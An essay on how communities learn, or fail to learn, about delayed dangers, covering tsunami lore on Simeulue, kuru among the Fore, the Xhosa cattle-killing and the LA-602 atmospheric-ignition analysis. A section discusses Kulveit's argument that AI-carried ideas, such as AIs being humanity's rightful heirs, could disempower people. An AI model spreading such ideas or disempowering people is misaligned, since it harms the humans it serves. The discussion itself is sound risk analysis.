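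Running uphill was also easy enough to do when in doubt. Near Sineubuk, in the southeast of the island, residents said that before 2004 they had built bamboo frames on a ridge, which families could cover with tarpaulins for shelter. When the land rose after another large earthquake in March 2005, the sea looked as though it had drawn back for a very long time. People feared another wave and stayed on high ground longer than they had in December. They had misread the sea, but this mistake did far less harm than ignoring a real tsunami would have.

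A memorable form was not enough to make a story work as a warning. Mainland communities in Aceh had oral literature about tsunamis, called *Ie-Beuna* around Banda Aceh and *Gloro* in Singkil, but according to Rahman and colleagues, people heard it as beautiful poetry, not as a warning. On Simeulue, people understood the story as instructions for what to do. The Moken, a seafaring people of the Surin Islands off Thailand, also acted on an inherited legend in 2004. *The Value of Indigenous Knowledge for Disaster Risk Reduction* (Baumwoll, 2008) recounts that the tsunami swept away their village but all of them survived.

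The smong story has a flaw that did not matter in 2004. The Earth Observatory of Singapore's *The Legend that Saves Lives* (2020) explains that the 1907 wave came from a "tsunami earthquake", a kind that can produce a large tsunami without very strong shaking. A smaller earthquake soon afterwards destroyed many houses, and people later came to remember the two as one, so they learned to run after violent shaking. The best warning of another tsunami earthquake, however, would be milder shaking that lasts for many minutes. Islanders who wait for violent shaking might stay at home until they see the sea draining away, though they might still leave in time if they go by how long the shaking lasts.

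## Kuru: a deadly practice whose cause went unseen

Unlike the Simeulue islanders who survived the 1907 tsunami, the Fore of Papua New Guinea's Eastern Highlands did not know what was killing their neighbours. Kuru, a fatal brain disease, entered their territory in about 1920. The Fore watched many hundreds of women and children die of it and searched hard for an explanation. People caught kuru by eating dead relatives at mortuary feasts, but most Fore continued the feasts until colonial officials stopped them for reasons unrelated to the disease.

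### How the feasts spread the disease

Kuru usually starts with headaches and aching joints, followed by unsteadiness. Patients lose the ability to walk, then to sit up, and eventually have trouble swallowing (Collinge, Whitfield and colleagues, 2008, *A clinical study of kuru patients with long incubation periods*). They die after about a year on average.

The infectious agent is a prion, a misfolded protein that makes normal copies of that protein misfold too. Prions sometimes arise by chance, and about one person in a million worldwide develops Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease (CJD) this way each year. Kuru probably began with one such case early in the 20th century, in or near the village of Uwami, just outside Fore territory. Relatives ate the body and some became infected. When they died, other relatives ate them in turn.

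Alpers (2008) points out in *The epidemiology of kuru* that many communities elsewhere ate their dead without harm. The Fore too had held such feasts for at least a decade or two before kuru reached them, and possibly for generations. Their experience suggested that the practice was safe, and it was, until they ate someone infected with prions.

The Fore ate their dead out of love. Whitfield, Pako and colleagues explain in *Mortuary rites of the South Fore and kuru* (2008) that people thought it much better for a body to be eaten by loving relatives than by worms or maggots. They also believed that the rites helped the dead person's souls reach the land of the ancestors. Women cut up and cooked the body, and they and their children ate it, including the brain, which carried most of the infection. Men in the south rarely ate human flesh and never ate the brain, and boys stopped taking part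 at about seven, when they moved to the men's house.

One inherited rule could have protected some children. Children aged three to six were not supposed to eat brain, because people believed it would stop them growing properly. But people enforced the rule only in some areas, and some believed brain was good for growth. Children asked for it as a delicacy, and their mothers indulged them.

From 1957 to 1959, adult women made up 60% of kuru cases, adult men 2%, and children and adolescents of both sexes the rest. Researchers recorded more than 2,700 cases in all, including about 1,000 deaths between 1957 and 1961. *The changing face of kuru* (Mathews, 2008) estimates that in the 1950s and 1960s the disease killed about a quarter of the female population of the South Fore, the worst-hit group. By 1962 the South Fore had 164 males for every 100 females.

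### Years between the feast and the illness

Mathews and other researchers asked villagers who had eaten whom, then compared the answers with later deaths. The table shows what the researchers learned in one village about the feasts for two women who died of kuru.

| Feast held in about | Later kuru deaths among women who took part | Years after the feast |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 1945, 1952, 1954, 1956 | 5, 12, 14, 16 |
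| 1946 | 1950, 1955 | 4, 9 |

These links depend on people's memories, and some of the women may have caught the disease at a different feast. But they show how confusing the pattern would have been to anyone living there. By the 1950s, deaths from the two feasts were mixed together, and women who had eaten the same body died up to 11 years apart.

Alpers puts the average incubation period, the time between infection and illness, at about 12 years, but some people took far longer to fall ill. In *Kuru fieldwork in 1981 … and beyond*, Klitzman (2008) identified three pairs of people who had been infected at the same feasts and became ill 21, 24 and 28 years later. Collinge and colleagues found 11 patients between 1996 and 2004, all born well before the feasts ended, and estimated that some had carried the infection for more than 50 years. In *‘We agreed that they could conduct an autopsy on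 my brother’*, Poki (2008) recalls a brother who had carried equipment and located patients for the early kuru researchers, and who developed the disease in 2002.

### Sorcery, and what the Fore did about it

The Fore explained kuru, like most serious illness, by sorcery. According to *Early perceptions of an epidemic* (Anderson 2008), they thought a sorcerer stole something connected with the victim, such as hair or discarded food, wrapped it in leaves with a stone, and left the bundle on swampy ground. They believed the victim weakened as the bundle rotted. This explanation fitted a slow decline well, and almost anyone could be a suspect.

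The Fore put great effort into acting on their belief that sorcerers caused kuru. The anthropologists Shirley Lindenbaum and Robert Glasse lived among them from 1961 to 1963. In *Understanding kuru*, Lindenbaum (2008) recounts that between April and August 1961 more than 70 patients travelled to the neighbouring Gimi people, where a healer treated them with bloodletting, bark and leaves. At home, men held divination tests to identify the sorcerers. The results often pointed to close neighbours or relatives, so people came to fear that their communities would break apart as well as lose their women.

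From November 1962 to March 1963, one community after another held public meetings to denounce sorcery. Some leaders proposed asking the colonial officer to take all the men to a remote place, leaving only women and children, to see whether kuru stopped. This was a reasonable test of the idea that local men were killing the women, but they never carried it out. If they had, women infected years earlier would have continued to fall ill. That might have cleared the men, but it would not have shown that the feasts were the cause.

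The Fore could change their minds about a disease when they had quick evidence. Many had blamed sorcery for yaws, a disfiguring infection, but went willingly for injections that cured it. A patrol officer wondered whether the cure had changed their beliefs about what caused yaws. Doctors had no injection that could cure kuru.

Outsiders also began with wrong explanations. One patrol officer thought kuru "must surely be psychological". In 1955 the district medical officer, Vincent Zigas, diagnosed a patient with acute hysteria. The following year Frank Earl, a medical assistant, saw ten people in the final stages of kuru, some of them very young children, and concluded that the disease was almost certainly an inflammation of the brain. Zigas then investigated further and began to suspect a virus.

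### How researchers found the cause

Zigas and the American doctor Carleton Gajdusek began a systematic study in 1957. They and their colleagues mapped the affected villages and found that kuru occurred only among the Fore and neighbours who married them. The Anga, who lived just across a river and did not intermarry with the Fore, had no cases.

By 1961, most medical investigators favoured a genetic explanation because kuru ran in families. The geneticist Henry Bennett asked Glasse and Lindenbaum to collect family trees, which he expected to confirm it. They found that many victims in the same family were not closely related by blood. The Fore readily adopted children and immigrants, and two unrelated people could become kin by sharing a formal meal. People who said they had "one blood" might have had no recent common ancestor.

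The family trees also showed that kuru was new. Deaths from it were common among young people and their parents but extremely rare among their grandparents. Glasse and Lindenbaum spent weeks walking from hamlet to hamlet, asking when kuru had first appeared in each, and traced its spread from Uwami into the South Fore. A purely genetic disease should have been much older, and a gene that killed so many young people should have become rare. The anthropologists suggested that people caught kuru at the feasts, which would explain why it affected women and children but few men. Few medical researchers took much notice at first.

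In 1959, the veterinary pathologist William Hadlow noticed that the brains of kuru patients resembled those of sheep with scrapie, a disease that could pass from one animal to another and caused symptoms only after a long delay. Gajdusek's team injected brain tissue from kuru patients into chimpanzees and planned to watch them for ten years. The first chimpanzee fell ill in 1965, after 20 months.

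The chimpanzee experiments proved that kuru was infectious but not that people caught it by eating. The best evidence that they did came from the patients' ages. In 1964 Alpers compared the cases from 1957–1959 with those from 1961–1963 and found that kuru had almost disappeared among the youngest children. If the feasts had caused kuru, the youngest patients should have been older each year after the feasts ended, and they were. No recorded patient was born after 1959. Children born after the feasts ended did not catch kuru from their mothers, even when the mothers had it while pregnant or breastfeeding. Alpers had put this evidence together by 1967, and in 1980 Gajdusek's laboratory transmitted kuru to monkeys by mouth.

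### An accidental cure

The feasts had nearly ended before research began. Government patrols reached the northernmost affected areas in 1947, and officers told villagers to give up warfare, sorcery and eating the dead. In the south, people continued to eat relatives in secret until the mid-1950s, when a road brought the administration closer. They had stopped altogether by the early 1960s. Officials and missionaries opposed eating the dead because they considered it perverse and illegal. According to Lindenbaum, neither they nor the Fore connected it with kuru. Mathews concludes that medical research contributed very little to ending the epidemic.

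Nobody intended the ban on the feasts to stop kuru, and its effect on the disease took years to show. Public feasts ended by the mid-1950s, yet about 1,000 people died of kuru in the five years from 1957. The first sign of success was that small children were no longer getting the disease, which Alpers saw only by comparing records from the whole region. If villagers had given up the feasts as an experiment, they might well have decided after five years that it made no difference. AI developers could similarly miss a failure that takes longer to appear than their tests last.

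### Why the neighbours learned and the South Fore did not

Kuru's cause was hard to find partly because symptoms appeared years after infection. Raw bitter cassava can make people sick within hours, but nobody felt ill after a feast, so kuru was more like the damage that cyanide does over years. By the time a woman became unsteady, she had probably attended many other feasts. The average South Fore political unit had about 180 people. If five of them died each year, about 60 would have died in the 12 years between a typical infection and the first symptoms.

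Many women also ate infected bodies and stayed healthy. Mead, Whitfield and colleagues (2008), in *Genetic susceptibility, evolution and the kuru epidemic*, trace much of this to two common versions of the prion protein gene, M and V. Everyone inherits two copies of the gene, and people with one M and one V are more resistant to kuru than people with two of the same version. Among 125 elderly women who had survived the epidemic, 69% had one of each, compared with 48% of young Fore today and 25% of children who had kuru. Anyone who suspected the feasts would have known healthy old women who had eaten at several.

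Women ate the dead and men mostly did not, which seems an obvious clue in hindsight. But men and women also lived in separate houses and did different work. The Fore noticed that women were dying and took this as evidence that men were attacking them.

These difficulties do not seem sufficient to explain the failure, because other peoples faced most of them and still stopped eating those who died of kuru. *Cultural factors that affected the spatial and temporal epidemiology of kuru* (Whitfield, Pako and colleagues, 2017) draws on interviews with 185 people who had taken part in or witnessed feasts across the region. Early in the epidemic, the Keiagana, Kamano and several other neighbouring groups decided that kuru was contagious and stopped eating its victims. Most of the North Fore did the same later. The South Fore and adjacent Gimi villages attributed kuru to sorcery and continued to eat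 the dead.

The interviews took place between 1996 and 2010, so what people later learned about kuru may have affected their memories. But the pattern of deaths supports their accounts. North of a line across the middle of the region, the last death was in 1985, while deaths to the south continued until 2009. The government had also reached the north several years earlier, but Whitfield and colleagues do not think this could explain a 24-year gap. The neighbouring groups had another advantage, since they did not let children eat the brain.

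To protect themselves, the neighbours only had to treat kuru as a disease that makes a body dangerous to eat, without knowing which feast had infected whom or that prions existed. Even the South Fore recognized that some diseases did this, and they refused to eat people who had died of dysentery or leprosy. The delay before symptoms appeared made it easy for them to miss the danger of eating kuru victims, but their belief that sorcery caused kuru was probably the main reason they didn't correct the mistake.

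### Would more time have helped?

The South Fore first saw kuru in about 1930 and gave up the feasts within about 30 years, only two or three times the average incubation period. With more time, they might have copied their neighbours, as most of the North Fore had. But copying could also spread the dangerous practice. The Gimi generally did not eat people who had died of kuru, but those living beside the South Fore adopted their custom and suffered far more deaths than other Gimi.

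Villages that kept the feasts might eventually have died out, while villages with the safer custom survived. Newcomers may have slowed this. *Population structure and migration in the Eastern Highlands of Papua New Guinea* (Quinn, Whitfield and colleagues, 2024) used genetic data to identify 47 probable migrants in the areas with the most kuru, 37 of them women. Some may have arrived after the feasts ended, but marriages like theirs could have kept a village going while its own women were dying.

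Genetic resistance was also spreading, though slowly. The V version makes up about 57% of the copies of the gene among young Fore, compared with 52% among young people from outside the kuru region. It could never have protected everyone, because when both parents have one M and one V, on average half their children inherit two copies of the same version. Some families in the Purosa valley, one of the worst-hit areas, have a rarer variant, G127V, that appears to give complete protection. Whitfield and colleagues speculate that it could have become common enough to limit the disease if the feasts had continued. That would have taken many more deaths, and the survivors would not have known why they were safer.

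More deaths alone would probably not have changed the South Fore's minds, since they could blame each new one on another sorcerer. In *‘Most people still believe that kuru is caused by sorcery’* (2008), Puwa, a Fore community leader who worked for the research project, reports that most people still blamed sorcery even after kuru had almost disappeared. They could explain the end of the epidemic by concluding that the kuru sorcerers had gone.

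## The Xhosa cattle-killing: when a whole community makes the fatal error

Unlike the South Fore, who could not see that their feasts were killing them, the Xhosa of southern Africa faced a danger that anyone could understand, since people who kill their cattle and stop planting will run out of food. Between April 1856 and May 1857 most of them did both, obeying a teenage prophet named Nongqawuse. *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (Peires 1987) gives estimates of 400,000 cattle slaughtered and 40,000 people dead of starvation. At least another 40,000 left home to look for food. These figures are rough. The cattle figure comes from a colonial official's letter of January 1857, four months before the killing ended. The death toll comes from a newspaper and a bishop, though it agrees with Peires's own estimate.

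### War, cattle disease and a prophecy

The Xhosa had lost large areas of land in wars with the British Cape Colony, and in 1847 Britain annexed about half of what they had left. In another war, from 1850 to 1853, British troops burned their crops and captured their cattle. Sir George Grey, who arrived as governor in late 1854, appointed magistrates over the chiefs and founded schools and missions to replace the Xhosa way of life with a European one.

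Then their cattle began to die. Lungsickness, a bacterial disease, reached the Cape in 1853 on a ship carrying Friesian bulls. Infected animals slowly suffocated, and some carried the disease for over a year before showing signs. The Xhosa fenced off their herds and burned the surrounding pasture, but the disease kept spreading. As many as 100,000 cattle died, according to *'Soft' Believers and 'Hard' Unbelievers in the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (Peires, 1986). One chief lost 2,400 of 2,500 cattle.

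In April 1856 Nongqawuse reported meeting strangers by a river who gave the names of men long dead. They told her the dead would rise, with new cattle, if people killed all their living animals, threw away their grain and stopped planting. They said the existing cattle were unclean because people who practised witchcraft had reared them. This version comes from William Gqoba, a Xhosa historian and newspaper editor who collected elders' memories and published them in 1888. Bradford and Qotole translated it in *Ingxoxo enkulu ngoNongqawuse (A Great Debate about Nongqawuse’s Era)*.

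Much of the prophecy was familiar to the Xhosa. They generally blamed epidemics on witchcraft or the anger of the spirits, and sacrificed cattle to put things right. They had also long culled animals that caught strange contagious diseases, according to LitNet's *PenAfrican*. Culling sick animals can protect healthy ones, but Nongqawuse told the Xhosa to kill the healthy ones too.

Owners also lost less by killing their herds than they would have in normal times. Suppose an owner with 100 cattle expected 80 to die of lungsickness. He could not eat the meat of diseased animals, but he could eat any he slaughtered before they fell sick. Killing the whole herd therefore lost him only the 20 he expected to survive, though he could have bred a new herd from those.

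Historians disagree about how much lungsickness explains the cattle-killing. Peires considers the disease a necessary cause, and the cases of two chiefs support his view. Anta's herds never caught it, and his was the only chiefdom that entirely refused to take part. Feni opposed the killing until April 1857, when the disease reached his cattle and he began to slaughter them, although the prophecy had already failed several times. But the Mfengu, African allies of the colony, reported losing 90% or more of their cattle to the disease, and almost all of them refused to join the killing. *Nongqawuse’s Prophecies Revisited* (Slingers, 2022) gives more weight to religious belief, and cites research by Christian Andreas showing that losses were very uneven and that the disease broke out more than a year before the killing began. Lungsickness probably made the prophecy easier to believe, but it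 does not explain why some people believed it and others did not.

### How belief survived the failed dates

Nongqawuse first promised the resurrection for mid-August 1856, and nothing happened. The Xhosa could still have recovered from this failure. The spring planting season was still ahead, so anyone who gave up on the prophecy could have sown a crop, and very few people had killed any cattle in Sandile's chiefdom, one of the largest.

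Instead, the Xhosa king, Sarhili, announced that it had failed because people had sold their cattle rather than sacrificing them. Nongqawuse added that they had to preserve each animal's "breath" so that it could rise again. Believers then took care to sacrifice an animal before selling its hide. They also seem to have decided that they had been wrong to exclude white settlers and Christians, and told both groups to kill their cattle too. When this appeal failed, they declared that whites could not be saved because they had killed the Son of God.

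A second wave of prophecies followed in September, and the killing in Sandile's chiefdom sped up. Further prophesied dates passed in November, January and February. By then believers mainly blamed the people who had refused to kill their cattle, because they thought the new herds could not rise until all the old cattle were dead.

This condition made the prophecy almost impossible to disprove. If there had been 10,000 homesteads, each 99.9% likely to obey, the chance of all of them obeying would have been about 1 in 22,000. Believers could therefore blame every failure on someone who had kept cattle alive, and they responded by attacking the refusers' herds and gardens. Their own losses gave them another reason to persist, since a man who had killed his whole herd would get it back only if Nongqawuse was right. Peires notes that the refusers' resistance delayed the discovery that the prophecies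 were false.

The Xhosa had excused a prophet's failure before. Mlanjeni, the leading prophet of the 1850–53 war, had promised to turn British bullets into water. When this failed, he blamed young warriors who had broken his ban on sex before battle. Like the Yi villagers with their diviners, people could accept that one attempt had failed and still trust the method.

Most Xhosa never visited Nongqawuse and relied on what others told them. Some visitors saw dark shapes in the water and came away convinced. Mjuza, whose father had been a famous prophet, was ready to believe until he met her and concluded that she was a fake. But it could be dangerous for people to report what they saw. One young woman recalled her father pointing out marvels on a hillside where she could see only thorn bushes. When she told him this, he threatened to kill her if she said it again.

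In Gqoba's account, the final sign was to come on the eighth day, when a red sun would rise and sink again, leaving the land in darkness. Believers shut themselves in their houses behind many doors, as instructed, and peeped out through the gaps. The sun crossed the sky as usual. The movement ended after the last predicted date passed in May 1857 without the prophecy coming true. Peires estimates that by then about 80% of the Xhosa were dead or wandering in search of food.

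### The people who refused

Peires calculates that at least 85% of men in the seven worst-affected chiefdoms were believers. He compared population counts from January and December 1857 and found that only 16.6% of the men were still there. This method assumes that those who left were believers. It would miscount a refuser who left because raiders had taken his herd, or a believer who found a way to stay.

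The Xhosa called the believers *amathamba*, "the soft ones", and the refusers *amagogotya*, "the hard ones". Peires found that religion, age, family and attitude to the British did not reliably separate the two groups, although most women supported the killing. He explains the names by economic interest. Being "soft" meant putting the community first, while many of the "hard" were wealthy men who had begun selling meat and grain that custom expected them to share. In Sandile's chiefdom, at least 6 of the 28 second-ranking headmen (21%) refused, compared with 5–10% of the population, though this difference is based on very few men.

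Bradford and Qotole read the name differently. An *igogo* was a seer, and a dictionary published in 1915 defined the verb *gogotya* partly as refusing to believe or obey one. They argue that some people rejected Nongqawuse on principle, because they had learned to distrust seers. If so, a minority had learned something useful from the failures of earlier prophets. But Peires reports that most refusers still believed in divination, prophecy and magic, so few can have rejected prophecy altogether.

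The killing caused the famine, but the Xhosa lost their land permanently because of decisions by the colonial government. Grey and other officials held that the chiefs had planned the killing to start a war, and on this false charge they took most of the Xhosa's land. By the end of 1857, 29,142 Xhosa had registered for work in the Cape Colony. Many Xhosa today blame the killing on a plot by Grey to trick their ancestors, an explanation Peires also rejects. Sirayi (1991), in *The African perspective of the 1856/1857 cattle-killing movement*, objects that nearly all white writers' theories place the root cause with the Xhosa themselves. Colonial rule could have done much of the damage, before and after the prophecy, without a plot.

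### Kulveit's argument about ideas carried by AI

In *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* (2026), Jan Kulveit uses the cattle-killing to argue that AI could remove a limit on how harmful a culture can become. Kulveit earlier co-wrote a paper on "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence over their economies, states and culture as AI takes over more of the work.

Kulveit begins with cultural evolution, using recipes for Black Forest cake as an example. No successful recipe is millions of words long or kills the cook. People rarely notice such limits because ideas have always depended on human memory, attention and survival.

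Kulveit thinks the last of these applied to the Xhosa prophecy. It destroyed the community that believed it, and as far as he knows nobody believes it now. Ideologies that last tend to harm outsiders instead. There is therefore a limit to how much a culture can harm its own carriers and still survive.

He compares this with the trade-off between virulence and transmission in disease. Suppose each carrier of a virus infects one new person a week. A strain that kills in two weeks infects two people per carrier, while one that kills in ten weeks infects ten, so the milder strain spreads further. But this protects only the species that the virus depends on. If a bird virus occasionally infects a person who cannot pass it on, killing that person does not slow its spread among birds, so nothing selects for strains that are mild in humans.

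AI could put people in the same position. If ideas came to spread and change mainly among AIs, harming humans would no longer cause an idea to die out. Kulveit gives a harmless early example. In 2024 Google's AI suggested putting glue in pizza sauce, based on an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. A journalist tried it and wrote about it, and AIs were soon citing the article to recommend an eighth of a cup. The recipe would have been unlikely to catch on among people sharing recipes with one another.

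Kulveit does not expect AIs to talk people into starving themselves. He thinks the ideas that succeed are more likely to be ones that lead people to spend resources on spreading them, such as the belief that AIs are humanity's rightful heirs. Giving people votes or wealth would not necessarily protect them, because culture shapes how they want to use both; he thinks the Xhosa, for example, would have voted to kill the cattle.

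### Did the prophecy die with its believers?

One reply to Kulveit points out that there are now more than nine million Xhosa, who form South Africa's second-largest ethnic group. Most of the believers did not die. Even if all 40,000 people who starved had been believers, many others survived and stopped believing after they saw the prophesied dates pass. William Philip, the son of believers, became a Christian minister and an activist who defended Gqoba's history in print.

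The wider hope lasted longer. Bradford and Qotole note that in 1859, supporters of Nongqawuse scattered across Cape farms were still talking of miracles. Peires describes prophecies of a coming redeemer that remained influential well into the twentieth century. These did not require anyone to destroy their food. The part that people could check, and that had harmed them most, disappeared, which looks more like learning than like a belief dying out with the people who held it.

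As Kulveit argues, an idea that harms its carriers can be at a disadvantage even if, like the Xhosa, they do not die out. But the cattle-killing shows how weak this protection can be, because the prophecy spread to most of the Xhosa before famine could stop it. The harm from some practices, as with kuru, also comes too late to stop them from spreading. Another reply cites Chinese immortality elixirs, which stayed popular for centuries despite being toxic.

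A further objection is that, by the same reasoning, most of the world's ideas should have evolved to be as bad as possible for the Xhosa, since they do not need Xhosa people to spread them. This has not happened. A process that does not depend on people's survival has no tendency to preserve them, but that does not give it a tendency to destroy them.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that AI culture must turn against humanity, but indifference can still do great harm. The colonial story of a war plot is closer to Kulveit's fear than the prophecy is. It spread among settlers and officials, whose lives did not depend on Xhosa welfare. People could repeat it without hating the Xhosa, and they lost nothing by being wrong. The story served as grounds for taking Xhosa land, and according to Bradford and Qotole it was still appearing in histories in the 1990s.

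For now, AIs depend on people to maintain their hardware and make replacement parts, so an idea that killed those people would soon stop spreading among AIs too. Some of the floor therefore remains until machines can do this work. Another reply to Kulveit compares AI with social media, where platforms already spread ideas whether or not the people who hold them prosper. Its author expects mild versions of the problem, and puts the chance of an existential one at perhaps 10% if people have AI advisers that do what their users intend. This is a personal guess, and it assumes developers have already solved much of the alignment problem.

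### What selection between groups can and cannot do

A fatal practice can die out without anyone understanding it, because groups that adopt it shrink or break up while others survive and perhaps take over their land. The Mfengu kept their cattle and gained land in this period. They could refuse without knowing any better than the believers whether the dead would rise, because they were allies of the colony and had little to gain from a prophecy that, in its early form, had them swept into the sea along with the whites. Anta's people may have escaped because their mountain pastures kept out the disease. Differences in loyalties, interests and circumstances protected the region by keeping its people from all making the same mistake.

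The believers tried to remove those differences. Chiefs who opposed the killing lost most of their followers to rivals who supported it, and relatives with spears threatened men who held back. In Mhala's chiefdom, seven of the ten leading councillors eventually slaughtered their herds, although the wealthy had resisted at first. If the believers had persuaded or forced everyone to take part, they would have discovered sooner that Nongqawuse was wrong, but the country would have had no cattle left.

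Survivors and neighbours could use what the cattle-killing had taught them, but the families that starved could not. Something of the lesson survives in the Xhosa language, where "uNongqawuse" can now also mean an impossibility. One reply to Kulveit makes the related point that people can watch a group adopt a harmful idea, see it suffer and decide not to follow. They cannot do this when the whole world adopts a belief at once, or when an AI disempowers everyone, because no group would be left outside to watch.

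## Nuclear weapons and reactors: calculating a danger before meeting it

In July 1942, physicists met in Berkeley, California, to plan an atomic bomb. Edward Teller feared that its heat might start a nuclear reaction in the air that would spread around the world and leave no survivors. Nobody had ever exploded an atomic bomb, so earlier generations could not have handed down a warning. The physicists had to work out whether this could happen from what they knew about atoms.

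Science is an inherited practice too. Physicists learn their equations from teachers and take most of the measurements behind them on trust. But unlike a cook following a cassava recipe, a physicist can put new numbers into an equation and predict what will happen in conditions nobody has met. Such predictions have sometimes been good enough to rely on and sometimes badly wrong.

### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

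Besides Teller, the Berkeley meeting included Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023). The bomb they had in mind would work by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Fusion, the joining of light nuclei, also releases energy, but nuclei repel each other and fuse readily only when they are extremely hot. Air is mostly nitrogen. If the bomb made nitrogen nuclei fuse, the energy released might heat the surrounding air enough for its nitrogen to fuse too, and the reaction would keep spreading.

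Bethe recalled in a 1982 interview, quoted in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, that he "didn't believe it from the first minute". He found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, still took the train to consult the physicist Arthur Compton. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) report in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that Compton later recalled the two men thinking they would need more experiments to rule out the danger.

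Before the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945, Bethe had estimated that the bomb would not produce the temperature or pressure needed to ignite the air. However, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Wiescher and Langanke think the physicists could not have ruled out ignition. Shortly before the test, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the air would ignite, according to Bethe's account in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

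Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the detailed argument that people usually cite in LA-602, a classified report for Los Alamos National Laboratory. The report dates from 1946, the year after Trinity, so it cannot have reassured anyone before the test. They may have done some of the work earlier. In a 1991 interview quoted by the forum user undefined314, Bethe said that Teller had given Konopinski the problem at Los Alamos and that the resulting papers put the question to rest.

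### Energy gained and energy lost

A nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy faster than it loses it. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared the two rates over a wide range of temperatures. The energy that fusion produces each second, per nitrogen nucleus, is

½ × *n* × ⟨σ*v*⟩ × *Q*

Here *n* is the number of nitrogen nuclei in each cubic centimetre, σ is the effective size of the target that one nucleus presents to another, *v* is their relative speed, and *Q* is the energy from one reaction. The angle brackets mean an average over all the speeds in a hot gas. The half is there because each reaction uses up two nuclei.

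Nobody knew σ, so the three men deliberately overestimated it. They assumed that nuclei with enough energy to overcome their repulsion would react every time they touched. For *Q* they used 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the energy released when two nitrogen nuclei turn into magnesium and helium, although many reactions would release less. They also considered other reactions, such as nitrogen with hydrogen from steam over the oceans, and concluded that these would add little.

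The main loss comes from electrons, which take energy from the hot nuclei and give it off as X-rays. Air is transparent to X-rays, so this energy escapes instead of heating the air nearby.

The three men called the ratio of energy losses to gains the "safety factor". It was in the thousands at lower temperatures, but it shrank as the air got hotter and reached a minimum of about 1.6 at a little over 10 MeV, which is more than 100 billion degrees. Even at that temperature, the air would lose energy faster than it gained it from fusion, so it would cool down.

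A factor of 1.6 leaves little room for error, but no bomb could get the air that hot. To keep enough of the energy in, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius. That would take roughly 1,500 tonnes of uranium or plutonium, even if every nucleus split and all the energy went into the air. At most 1% of a bomb's energy could heat the air in this way, and Trinity released about as much energy as the complete fission of one kilogram, so it fell short by a factor of about 100 million.

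Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still admitted a "distant" possibility that some more complicated kind of burning could keep going. They recommended further work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory basis in experiment. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Wiescher and Langanke write that officials did not tell the experimenters directly what the measurements were for. The measurements showed that fusion was less likely than assumed in LA-602.

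The calculation drew on work from 1938, when Teller and George Gamow used the same kind of average over speeds to work out how fast nuclei react inside stars. The sun gave physicists a working example of fusion, though nobody had seen an atmosphere burn.

### Where "three in a million" came from

Popular accounts often claim that the physicists went ahead after calculating a three-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* traces the figure to a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. She wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had been higher than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. The scientist H. C. Dudley repeated the figure in 1975, and Bethe replied that ignition was impossible.

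LA-602 does not support the figure, because it compares rates of energy production and loss and gives no probability. If its reasoning is right, the chance of ignition is zero. Anyone who wants a number above zero has to estimate how likely the reasoning is to be wrong.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected about 6 megatons, and *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives the predicted range as 4 to 8, but the bomb yielded 15. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) describes the test as the largest American nuclear explosion. Fallout reached inhabited islands within hours, overexposed about 665 islanders to radiation and forced the evacuation of three atolls. It also contaminated a Japanese fishing boat so badly that one of the crew died.

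The bomb got much of its energy by fusing two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium. At the 1942 Berkeley meeting, Konopinski had suggested looking into tritium. Bravo made its own tritium during the explosion, when neutrons struck the lithium in its solid fuel. The designers counted on one form of lithium, lithium-6, to produce tritium and treated another, lithium-7, as inert. But most of the lithium was lithium-7, and The National Interest's *America’s Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon Almost Killed The People Who Helped Build* explains that the neutrons also turned it into tritium and helium.

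Castle Bravo's yield was 2.5 times what its designers expected. If LA-602 had underestimated nitrogen fusion by the same factor, its lowest safety factor would have been 0.64 instead of 1.6, and fusion would have produced energy faster than X-rays carried it away. Trinity still would not have ignited the atmosphere, because it could not heat nearly enough air.

Bravo's designers wanted the most likely yield, and an estimate of that kind could be too high or too low. According to Sonicbomb, another bomb in the same series produced much less than predicted, while two produced more than double. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller instead wanted an upper limit, so they could exaggerate every doubtful number to offset their mistakes. This works only for reactions that the calculation includes. Bravo's designers had set the contribution of lithium-7 at zero, so doubling it would not have helped them.

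### The chance that a safety argument is wrong

Suppose scientists calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. Ord and colleagues point out that this is only the probability if their argument is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. The full probability is then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

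The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose the argument has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is still only one in a thousand. The second half of the formula gives 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is therefore about a thousand times the scientists' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that they made a mistake.

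Making the calculated risk smaller hardly changes this. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. With the same one-in-a-thousand guesses, replacing one in a billion with 10⁻⁴⁰ would lower the total only from 1.001 in a million to 1.000 in a million.

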